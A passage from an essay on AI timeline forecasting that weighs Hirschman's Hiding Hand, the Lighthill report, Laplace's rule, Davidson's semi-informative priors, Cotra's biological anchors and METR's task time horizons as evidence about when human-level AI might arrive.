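| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 |

On average, projects cost 39% more than planned and delivered 10% less. Most had a figure for only cost or only benefit, but the averages were similar for the 327 with both, which cost 53% more and delivered 11% less. Flyvbjerg found that in 80% of projects, benefits did not grow more than costs relative to the plan. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) treats this as the Hiding Hand's "evil twin", in which optimism leads planners into trouble and nothing rescues them.

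Hirschman's own evidence was much thinner. He studied 11 projects and admitted in private that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes". The paper mill lost money throughout the 1970s. Flyvbjerg also denies that anyone needs to be tricked into starting a good project. He points out that builders have finished a number of prominent megaprojects on time and on budget. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) discusses this passage.

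Flyvbjerg's figures are strong evidence against Hirschman's claim about what typically happens, but they don't show that most of the projects were mistakes. A project that missed its cost and benefit estimates by the average amounts would still break even if planners had expected benefits worth 1.54 times the cost (1.39 ÷ 0.90). Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accuses Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man, and finds the Hiding Hand more common than its opposite in a sample of 161 World Bank projects. Ika looks for projects that did badly on measures such as budget but succeeded anyway, which seems an easier standard to meet than beating the original forecast of benefits.

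Hirschman's argument could also be stronger for research than for infrastructure. A discovery can be worth a thousand times what it cost, whereas a bridge's benefits are limited by the traffic it can carry, so one discovery could make up for many failures. Flyvbjerg found that the successful fifth of his projects did not make up for the rest, but research might be different. To show that it is, Hirschman's defenders would need similar figures for research programmes, including those that failed.

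### Backing the unlikely approach

The philosophers of science Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens studied how a scientific community should divide its effort between rival approaches to a problem. If everyone works on the most promising approach, the last few people to join add very little, so the community would do better if some of them tried another approach.

Suppose that ten researchers working on the leading approach have a 50% chance of solving a problem. If one leaves to try an unpopular approach with a 6% chance of success, the other nine still have a 49% chance. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.51 × 0.94), or about 52%. That is two percentage points higher than if all ten had stayed, even though the unpopular approach will probably fail.

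AI's own history supports the general idea. The four AI researchers who won early Turing Awards, computer science's highest honour, all favoured programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Nearly all of today's leading systems use the rival approach, neural networks, which learn from examples. If everyone had followed the prize-winners, the field would have started on neural networks much later.

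But this argument doesn't require anyone to be too optimistic. When all ten researchers share the leading approach, each has about a 5% chance of solving the problem and getting the credit. One who leaves for a neglected method has a 6% chance. An ambitious researcher could therefore be 94% sure of failing and still have a good reason to switch. In practice, someone may need more faith than that to spend a career on a neglected method, but they can believe the method could work without having any view about when.

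Published dates are more clearly useful when many firms have to be ready at the same time. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out how small chip features should be in each future generation, and roughly when. Companies that made chipmaking machines or supplied materials could start work on new products years before anyone ordered them. The schedule became more likely to hold because so many firms were working to it.

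These roadmaps worked partly because engineers knew the next step and could list the obstacles. Researchers have no such agreed list for human-level AI. A company building a data centre can use a date for the next generation of chips, but suppliers can't work out what to make from a date for human-level AI.

### Lighthill and British funding

The best-known case of optimism backfiring comes from Britain. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted to buy an American computer. The council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who had not worked in AI, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading about the subject and writing to researchers.

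The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) approves of work on automation and on computer models of the brain and mind, but it is harsh about the work meant to connect the two. Lighthill called this work "Building Robots", although he included programs that solved puzzles or used language. He judged that a general-purpose program, the field's long-term aim, "seems as remote as ever". His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows so quickly that a faster computer barely helps. Programs did well only when programmers had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow problem.

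Lighthill also used the field's predictions against it. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it would be wise to first compare past predictions with performance. He refused to base any research decision on speculation about the next century.

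A later introduction to the report describes "a massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only after a meeting in September 1982.

But failed predictions probably weren't the main cause. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have worried about costs. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, which would have set him against much of AI even if its claims had been modest. There was also a local quarrel about Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped" AI there,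 because the university could carry on with the main work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own reputation, so the letter is weak evidence that the report did any good, but it suggests that he didn't see the report mainly as a punishment for bad forecasts.

The inflated predictions made the field easier to attack. Turing had said that conjectures were harmless if people kept them separate from facts, and the researchers who sent Lighthill predictions about the 1980s made it harder for the rest of the field to maintain that separation. Still, Lighthill could have made nearly all the same criticisms if nobody had named a date.

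Pessimistic dates can also affect research. Lighthill reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge, before 2000. They were right. Funders who act on such a forecast can help make it true, but American laboratories had much more money and didn't build human-level AI by 2000 either.

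### Was there a first AI winter?

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the claim, often made in popular histories, that AI went through a first "winter" from 1974 to 1980, when funding and confidence collapsed because researchers had promised too much. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computer science's main professional body. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by about 19% a year before the supposed winter and by more than 20% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% over the nine years.

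Membership doesn't measure funding, since people can join a society out of curiosity. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, and their staff and graduates were the people most likely to write the memoirs. But he doubts that Lighthill, writing about British research, caused an international collapse. The United States had its own reason for cutting back. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had reportedly been spending more on AI than the rest of the world put together. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam era about military influence on universities, barred the agency from funding work that wasn't directly related to military needs. That restriction would have hurt laboratories whether or not they had made predictions.

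Machine translation is a better example of disappointment leading to cuts. American funding largely stopped after a critical 1966 report from ALPAC, a committee that government agencies had set up to investigate progress. The field depended on a few sponsors and had little progress to show them.

Researchers in other parts of computing, such as graphics and databases, were also too optimistic in these years. Haigh notes that the technology eventually surpassed their predictions. Those fields also produced things customers could use along the way, while early AI had few products with clear commercial potential. Funders seem to forgive missed dates more easily when a field has produced something useful in the meantime.

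Haigh thinks the real AI winter came later. In a second column for Communications of the ACM, he describes a government-funded boom in expert systems in the 1980s, followed by a slump that lasted two decades. The failed promises of that boom were mostly about what narrow commercial programs could do, so the episode isn't strong evidence about how predicted dates for human-level AI affect research.

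Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and gave it ten years to develop a new kind of computer that would run many processors in parallel to draw logical inferences and would eventually let people talk to it in ordinary language. By 1992 the engineers had working parallel machines and software for them, but they had not produced a computer that could hold an ordinary conversation. Customers were buying cheaper general-purpose machines.

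The date was useful here because it gave the ministry a set point, after ten years, at which to compare the results with the plan. Someone who had funded human-level AI "within a generation" would have had no obvious point at which to stop. But a deadline doesn't show whether funders have chosen the right machine, and the project had little commercial effect even though it met some of its engineering aims.

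The Japanese plan also brought money into AI research in Britain, where the government started the Alvey Programme partly in response to it. The programme included AI, so Japan's ambitious ten-year target helped to restore British AI research in the 1980s, after failed predictions had helped to justify cutting it in the 1970s.

### Who benefits from an early date

According to Haigh, AI's health in its first decades depended on persuading rich sponsors that "spectacular success was just around the corner". Researchers had few products to sell and needed expensive computers, so they had a financial reason to be optimistic. John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding application for the Dartmouth conference.

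AI companies now have products, but they also need far more money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported OpenAI's two research dates alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. Spending that much is far easier to justify if an automated researcher is two years away than if it is twenty. Investors can therefore read a date as something closer to a promise, even if the staff treat it as a goal.

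This financial interest doesn't make the dates wrong. People inside a company can see its unreleased models, so they may know more than outsiders, though they may also have more reason to exaggerate. Independent forecasters may also have a reason to favour early dates, since a safety organisation can raise money more easily if the danger seems close. But an interest does reduce how much trust an unsupported date deserves, because listeners who can't check the reasoning have to rely on the speaker's honesty and past accuracy.

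McCarthy had similar reasons to be optimistic but later declined to name a date. He thought that human-level AI needed fundamental new ideas and that nobody could predict when those would come, and he joked that it might take four to four hundred years. He wasn't pessimistic about the field, though, and he argued against Lighthill in a televised debate in 1973. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* discusses Lighthill's report as a guide to funding. In it he also objected that most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately" over the report's three categories. He was defending AI as the study of intelligence in its own right, which didn't require predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

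McCarthy's argument is a good reason to refuse to name a single year, but it doesn't rule out a forecast. Someone who doesn't know which ideas are missing can still give a wide range of dates with a probability for each, and his "four to four hundred years" is nearly that already. He may also have been wrong that new ideas were the obstacle. If more data and computing power turn out to be enough, the date depends partly on things people can measure.

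It was also easier for McCarthy to refuse to give a date than for many others. ARPA gave Stanford, where he ran the AI laboratory, generous grants without requiring specific results, at least until the rules changed. The same approach to funding helped produce the internet and early computer graphics. A researcher who has to win over a sceptical sponsor every two years may feel that a date is necessary, but the research itself does not require one.

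Researchers need to believe that the problem can be solved and that they can finish something worthwhile before their funding runs out. The timescale also matters a little, because someone who was certain that human-level AI was 500 years away would probably work on something else. But it's enough to think that it might come within a working lifetime, and a person can think that while doubting every particular date.

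## What seventy years without success imply for the next twenty or fifty

AI became a research field at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so the search for human-level AI is now 70 years old. That number alone is enough to estimate roughly how much longer the search will take, without judging how close today's systems are.

### A chance that never changes

The simplest assumption is that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving in every year. If that chance is 3.4%, the median arrival date is always 20 years away, so a forecaster can honestly keep saying "20 years". The probability of no success halves every 20 years, and 70 years is three and a half such periods. If the yearly chance had been 3.4% since 1956, the probability of getting this far without success would have been 0.5^3.5, or about 9%. With a yearly chance of about 1.4%, which gives a median of 50 years, it would have been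 0.5^1.4, or about 38%.

The 9% is the probability of 70 years without success if the 20-year belief is true, not the probability that the belief is true. The latter also depends on how plausible the belief was at the start and what the alternatives were. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1956 should now give the 20-year rate a probability of 19% and the 50-year rate 81%, so the failures count against "always 20 years" but don't come close to ruling it out.

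A defender of the 20-year figure could reply that the yearly chance used to be much lower and has only recently reached 3.4%. That may well be right, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. But the defender then has to explain what changed and by how much, which can't be worked out from the length of the search.

### Laplace's rule

The person with two candidate rates responded to failure by shifting belief towards the slower one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did the same with every possible rate at once. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, applies equally to something that has never happened.

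Let *p* be the unknown chance of success in any year, and suppose that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failed years, the probability that the next *m* years fail too is

∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance of success within *m* years is therefore *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). With *n* = 70, this gives 22% for the next 20 years and 41% for the next 50.

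The chance reaches one half when *m* = *n* + 1, so the median wait is now 71 years. Each failed year adds a year to the wait and so moves the predicted date two years later. A forecaster who followed the rule would have predicted a wait of 20 years in 1975, 50 years in 2005 and 71 years today. The forecasters whose predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, decade after decade, were evidently not reasoning this way as a group.

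Philosophers and statisticians argued about the rule long before anyone applied it to AI, and Zabell (1989) uses their debate to examine how far probability can explain reasoning from past to future. For AI, the main problem is that the rule's initial odds are too high. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that the rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have given much lower odds, and starting with such high odds makes the rule's estimate too high even after 70 years without success.

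People make the same mistake when they reason that whatever has lasted *Y* years will probably last about another *Y*. Davidson's example is a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down after another month, because we know most buildings last much longer.

### Davidson's repair

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956 and was told each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what chance this person should give AGI by 2036. A prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence, and Davidson called his "semi-informative" because it uses some common sense about research but no knowledge of how AI works.

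His formula has two adjustable numbers. The chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, and *v* controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that estimate. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. If *v* is very large, failures have almost no effect on the estimate. Davidson mostly used *v* = 1, so a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 drops to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures. With *v* = 10, the estimate would fall only to 1 in 110. That seemed to him too small a drop, because a hundred failures should somewhat surprise that forecaster.

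The result depends mostly on *N*. Davidson chose *N* by looking at reference classes, groups of past or possible events that resemble the invention of AGI.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1 in 300 (cautious) or 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
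| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten candidates, of which he expected fewer than one to arrive within a decade | Below 1 in 100 |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long they took to resolve | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson thought the top row the most relevant. A median of 75 years would suggest a first-year chance of about 1 in 76 if the 11 cases were a fair sample, but he had listed only successes, so he lowered the figure. The data on conjectures are the best of the four, but he trusted them least, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 300 gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years of research.

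The next choice is when to start counting failures. Davidson mainly used 1956, but also tried 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, moving the start to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, which would cut the probability to 0.2% if every year counted equally. There was much less technological progress in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one, so Davidson weighted the years by progress. The time before 1956 then counted as only 139 modern years, and the probability was 3.1%.

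With *v* = 1 and 70 years without success, the updated chance of success within *m* years is *m* / (*N* + 69 + *m*).

| Assumption | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.4% a year | 50% | 82% | 20 years |
| Constant 1.4% a year | 24% | 50% | 50 years |
| Laplace's rule | 22% | 41% | 71 years |
| First-year chance of 1 in 100 | 11% | 23% | 169 years |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300 | 5% | 12% | 369 years |
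| First-year chance of 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 1,069 years |

The table also helps in judging the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long and failed. In 1956, a forecaster who started at 1 in 300 would have given a 5.1% chance of success within the first 16 years. By 2020, after 64 years without success, the same forecaster's estimate for the next 16 years would have fallen only to 4.2%, so most of the pessimism came from the starting estimate. Failure lowers an optimist's 16-year estimate far more, from 94% in 1956 to 20% in 2020 under Laplace's rule.

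### Counting effort instead of years

So far each calendar year has counted as one attempt. But a year in which thousands of people work on AI with powerful computers should perhaps count for more than one in which a few dozen people shared a mainframe.

Alternatively, Davidson counted one attempt each time the total amount of AI research ever done grew by 1%. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, which he treated as typical, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11%. At that pace, one calendar year of AI research contains as many 1% steps as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more years of trying. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years. The faster pace adds past failures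 as well as future attempts, but the starting estimate was so low that the extra failures reduce it only slightly.

Davidson also counted attempts by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into developing a system. Here an attempt is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used. He guessed that five doublings of compute matter as much as one doubling of total research. Compute grew by nearly 18 factors of ten from what a dollar would buy in 1956 to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. On the same scale as before, that is about 190 years of failure. If the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036, the growth he expected is worth about 37 more years, and he calculated a 7% chance of AGI by then. If it costs $100 billion, the growth is worth about 69 more years, and he calculated a 13% chance.

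His central estimate for compute was higher still, at 15%, because he averaged in other methods based on biology. One of them starts the count only when a training run reaches the amount of calculation that a human brain might do in two weeks, which excludes nearly all the failures. Counting by compute does raise the near-term probability, but part of the rise from 4% to 15% comes from the later start.

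| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036. To combine them, he gave the three ways of counting equal weight and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had given AGI a good chance of arriving before 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary from a group that studies AI trends, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2044 and puts the median arrival date after 2100.

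Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. No system met his definition by 2025, so this is the better figure to quote now. It still depends on forecasts he made in 2021, including a central assumption that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036.

### Objections

Nobody agrees on the right reference class. Davidson's reviewers suggested several others, such as ancient ambitions like immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time from first idea to working machine (from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, in the case of flight). He said he didn't know what numbers these would give. He responded by using several classes, trusting none very far and reporting a range. This is sensible, but it largely concedes the objection. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 changes the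 2036 figure sixfold, and forecasters have to use judgement to choose a value in that range.

A related worry is that the same method would give decent odds of finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answered that a forecaster would use different inputs there. People looked for the stone for centuries, no serious scientific field is looking now, and there is much more reason to think it impossible. Human brains, by contrast, show that general intelligence can exist. I have no objection to these inputs, but Davidson's answer shows how much the result depends on the forecaster's background knowledge.

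The method also leaves out visible progress. It counts a year in which people mistook a chatbot for a human as a failure, just like 1957. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. In 2021 he thought they should lower the chance for the next few years, because AI systems were still far from AGI. A forecaster impressed by progress since then would adjust upwards.

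He checked whether it matters that AGI probably needs several achievements rather than a single success in one year. If it needs two independent ones, and the forecaster doesn't know whether one is already complete, the 4.2% rises to 5.4%, because success was less likely in the early years and more of the probability falls later. But the chance depends heavily on how many achievements are known to remain. Under Laplace's rule, the chance by 2036 is 20% if one is missing and 0.8% if three independent ones are, since all three have to happen.

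Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the unit of time. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years is 99% instead of 91%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a formula that gives the same answer in months or years. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m*). For the next 20 years this gives 22.2%, against 22.0% from the original rule, so the choice of unit hardly affects forecasts made today. Davidson avoids the problem by fixing the chance of success over a long period, such as the first century, and calculating the chance for each smaller unit from that.

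Choosing among years, research and compute is harder, because they measure different things and their central estimates range from 4% to 15%. Davidson weights them equally, which is reasonable when we don't know which is best, but doesn't show that the average is right.

### Why a wide distribution is easier to defend than a date

Even a forecaster who fully accepted one of these models couldn't use it to defend a single date. Under Laplace's rule, the median wait is 71 years, but there is a 10% chance of success within 8 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 639. With a constant 3.4% chance each year, the same range is 3 to 66 years. Uncertainty about which model to use widens the range further.

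The width of a forecast matters for decisions. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 2076, and a government needs ten years to prepare. One is sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2066 and 2086. The other thinks it has a constant 1.4% chance of arriving each year, which implies a 13% chance that it arrives in the next ten years, before the government could be ready. The government could safely delay preparing if it believed the first forecaster, but probably not if it believed the second.

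Recent revisions are another reason to give wide ranges. Eli Lifland moved his median date 29 years earlier between 2021 and 2025, and by January 2026 he had moved it four years later. New evidence can justify changes of that size, but a forecaster who expects more such evidence should give a range wide enough to allow for it.

A wide distribution can still be wrong. Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, so if it arrives by then, that will count heavily against his forecast compared with one that gave 50%. Forecasters also shouldn't keep the range wide out of caution when good evidence supports narrowing it. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who could use everything they knew about AI, gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree AGI exists before 2100. Davidson gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100. The definitions differ, but most of the gap probably comes from evidence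 he deliberately left out.

Someone who gives human-level AI a 50% chance within 20 years therefore needs evidence other than the length of the search. To get from Laplace's 22% to 50%, they need evidence that is about three and a half times as likely if human-level AI is coming within 20 years as if it isn't. To get there from the 5% that follows from a first-year chance of 1 in 300, they need evidence that is about 18 times as likely.

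## Dates derived from hardware and performance trends

A forecaster who derives a date from a trend needs a quantity that grows steadily and a reason to think human-level AI will arrive when that quantity reaches a certain threshold. For decades the usual quantity was computing power, but since 2025 many forecasters have used the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Forecasters have had more trouble justifying the threshold than the trend.

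### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. He assumed that he could estimate how much computation the brain does, that computing power would keep growing on trend until machines matched the brain, and that people would by then know how to make such a machine intelligent.

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions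 a second for the whole brain.

His earlier estimate had been ten times lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls starting from the same billion for the retina but scaling up by the number of neurons. Neither method is obviously right, but with exponential growth the choice has a fairly small effect on the date. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by about five years.

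Moravec thought that chess supported his figure. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also from 1998, he estimated that IBM's Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's computing power. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about a thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were roughly equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so Moravec could have assumed a third if Deep Blue had been ten times as powerful.

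Moravec's hardware forecast was very good. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010, and they did in 2008. But nobody knew how to turn a 2008 supercomputer into a human-level AI. He also expected cheap machines to have brain-level hardware in the 2020s, and that forecast has the same gap, because people can own enough hardware without knowing what to run on it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

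In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more careful version of Moravec's forecast, known as "biological anchors". Moravec had estimated when computers could run something as complex as a brain, whereas Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train such a system. Training takes far more computation than running because the system must process a vast number of examples and be adjusted along the way. Her target was transformative AI, which she pictured as a system able to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research.

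She first estimated the size of a neural network comparable to a brain, and then how much training it would need. The amount depended on how long the system would have to act before it received feedback, which might be a second for predicting a word and much longer for carrying out a plan. She also considered stranger benchmarks, such as all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution, and took a weighted average of the estimates.

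She estimated how much computation developers could afford by multiplying what they would spend on a training run by the computation a dollar would buy, then adjusting for improvements in algorithms. Forecasters call the result effective compute. The predicted date is the year when effective compute reaches the requirement. According to blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, the model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

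Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040. Her main reason was that she now thought AI would only need to automate AI research itself, because the automated researchers could then quickly build systems that did everything else. Such work might also need less training on long tasks. She had also underestimated, by a factor of almost ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, though at the growth she expected, correcting this brought the date forward by less than two years.

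Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She notes that this implies that what she had learned was about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by then as if it wasn't. That is slightly weaker than the evidence needed to raise the probability within 20 years from Laplace's 22% to 50%.

Later forecasters changed the model's inputs.

| Forecast | Median | Main change |
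|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | About 2050 | |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 2040 | Lower bar for transformative AI |
| Tom Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | AI speeds up AI research |
| John Crox, 2025 | 2030 | Measured growth in place of the earlier estimates |

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains the last row. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year, but Epoch AI's data put the growth at 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow about 30% a year but which tripled each year.

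Her main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She suspected that progress on such a narrow task would overstate progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a halving time of two to three years. She warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. A threefold yearly gain would halve the computation needed in under eight months.

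Because growth compounds, this error had a large effect on the forecast date. If developers have to increase effective compute by twelve powers of ten, roughly the scale Alexander describes, it takes them 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold mistake about how much computation the brain does moves the date by two years at most. The growth rate therefore mattered more than the strange biological benchmarks, on which critics spent much of their effort.

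Crox's corrected inputs give a date close to what many forecasters now expect, which Alexander counts in the method's favour. But human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether 2030 is right, and the forecasters may agree because they have all watched the same growth in computing power. The episode does show that Cotra's original range was too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI risk, had criticised her for using single values rather than ranges for important growth rates.

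### "Thirty years from now"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that deriving dates from hardware trends is a mistake. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. He argues that Moravec could graph only the computing power available, while the amount needed keeps falling as knowledge grows, and nobody can say how fast.

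Yudkowsky argues that we can't get the missing numbers from the brain because machines use computation so differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know less about how brains and AI systems use computation.

Yudkowsky cites a joke by the writer Charles Platt that any forecast puts human-level AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. In 1993 the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Cotra's median in 2020 was also about thirty years away. Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters could reach this number by adjusting inputs they knew little about, especially algorithmic progress.

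He proposed a test of that input. If algorithms had improved only as fast as Cotra assumed, they would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods should then have been able to match a recent Go program, given 8 to 16 times its computing power. He found that implication absurd. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be far too low, so this was a very good criticism.

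The thirty-year law itself, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, is weaker. Moravec's 1988 forecast put it only 22 years away, and by 2022 Cotra's put it 18 years away. If she had kept to thirty years, her median would have moved to 2052. Yudkowsky imagines Open Philanthropy replying that its method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years, so the date was fixed and just happened to be thirty years away in 2020. He answers that it is easy to find a trend that fits once the results are in.

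Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the model but still finds it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way of setting limits on the date. This fits part of Yudkowsky's argument. If a wasteful way of building human-level AI will be affordable by 2060, better knowledge should only bring the date forward. A forecaster can use the model to argue against very late dates even if its median is worthless, provided the wasteful method would work.

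Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a different route that needed less computing power, rather than improve the existing one. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened so far. Yudkowsky was right that a date in the 2050s was probably too late, but the reason so far has been faster progress with neural networks.

### Timing the tasks

Moravec and Cotra had no way to check whether AI was getting closer to human level as its computing power grew. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure that directly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software and related fields. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

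METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. For 21 tasks without usable times, researchers estimated how long a person would need.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

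P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The bracket is zero when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

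From 2019 to early 2025 the longest horizon grew from 2 seconds (GPT-2) to 110 minutes (OpenAI's o3). A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

Later measurements show faster growth. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, against 165 days with the old tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend line. Poleg, a writer who tracks METR's results, used data up to April 2026 and gives a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, or just over four months. Much of the apparent change from seven months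 to four comes from counting only recent models, and part comes from changing the tasks.

When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model fails enough of the tasks. Most of the 2025 tasks took people well under a day, and the longest took 30 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, small changes in the few hard ones can change the estimate a lot.

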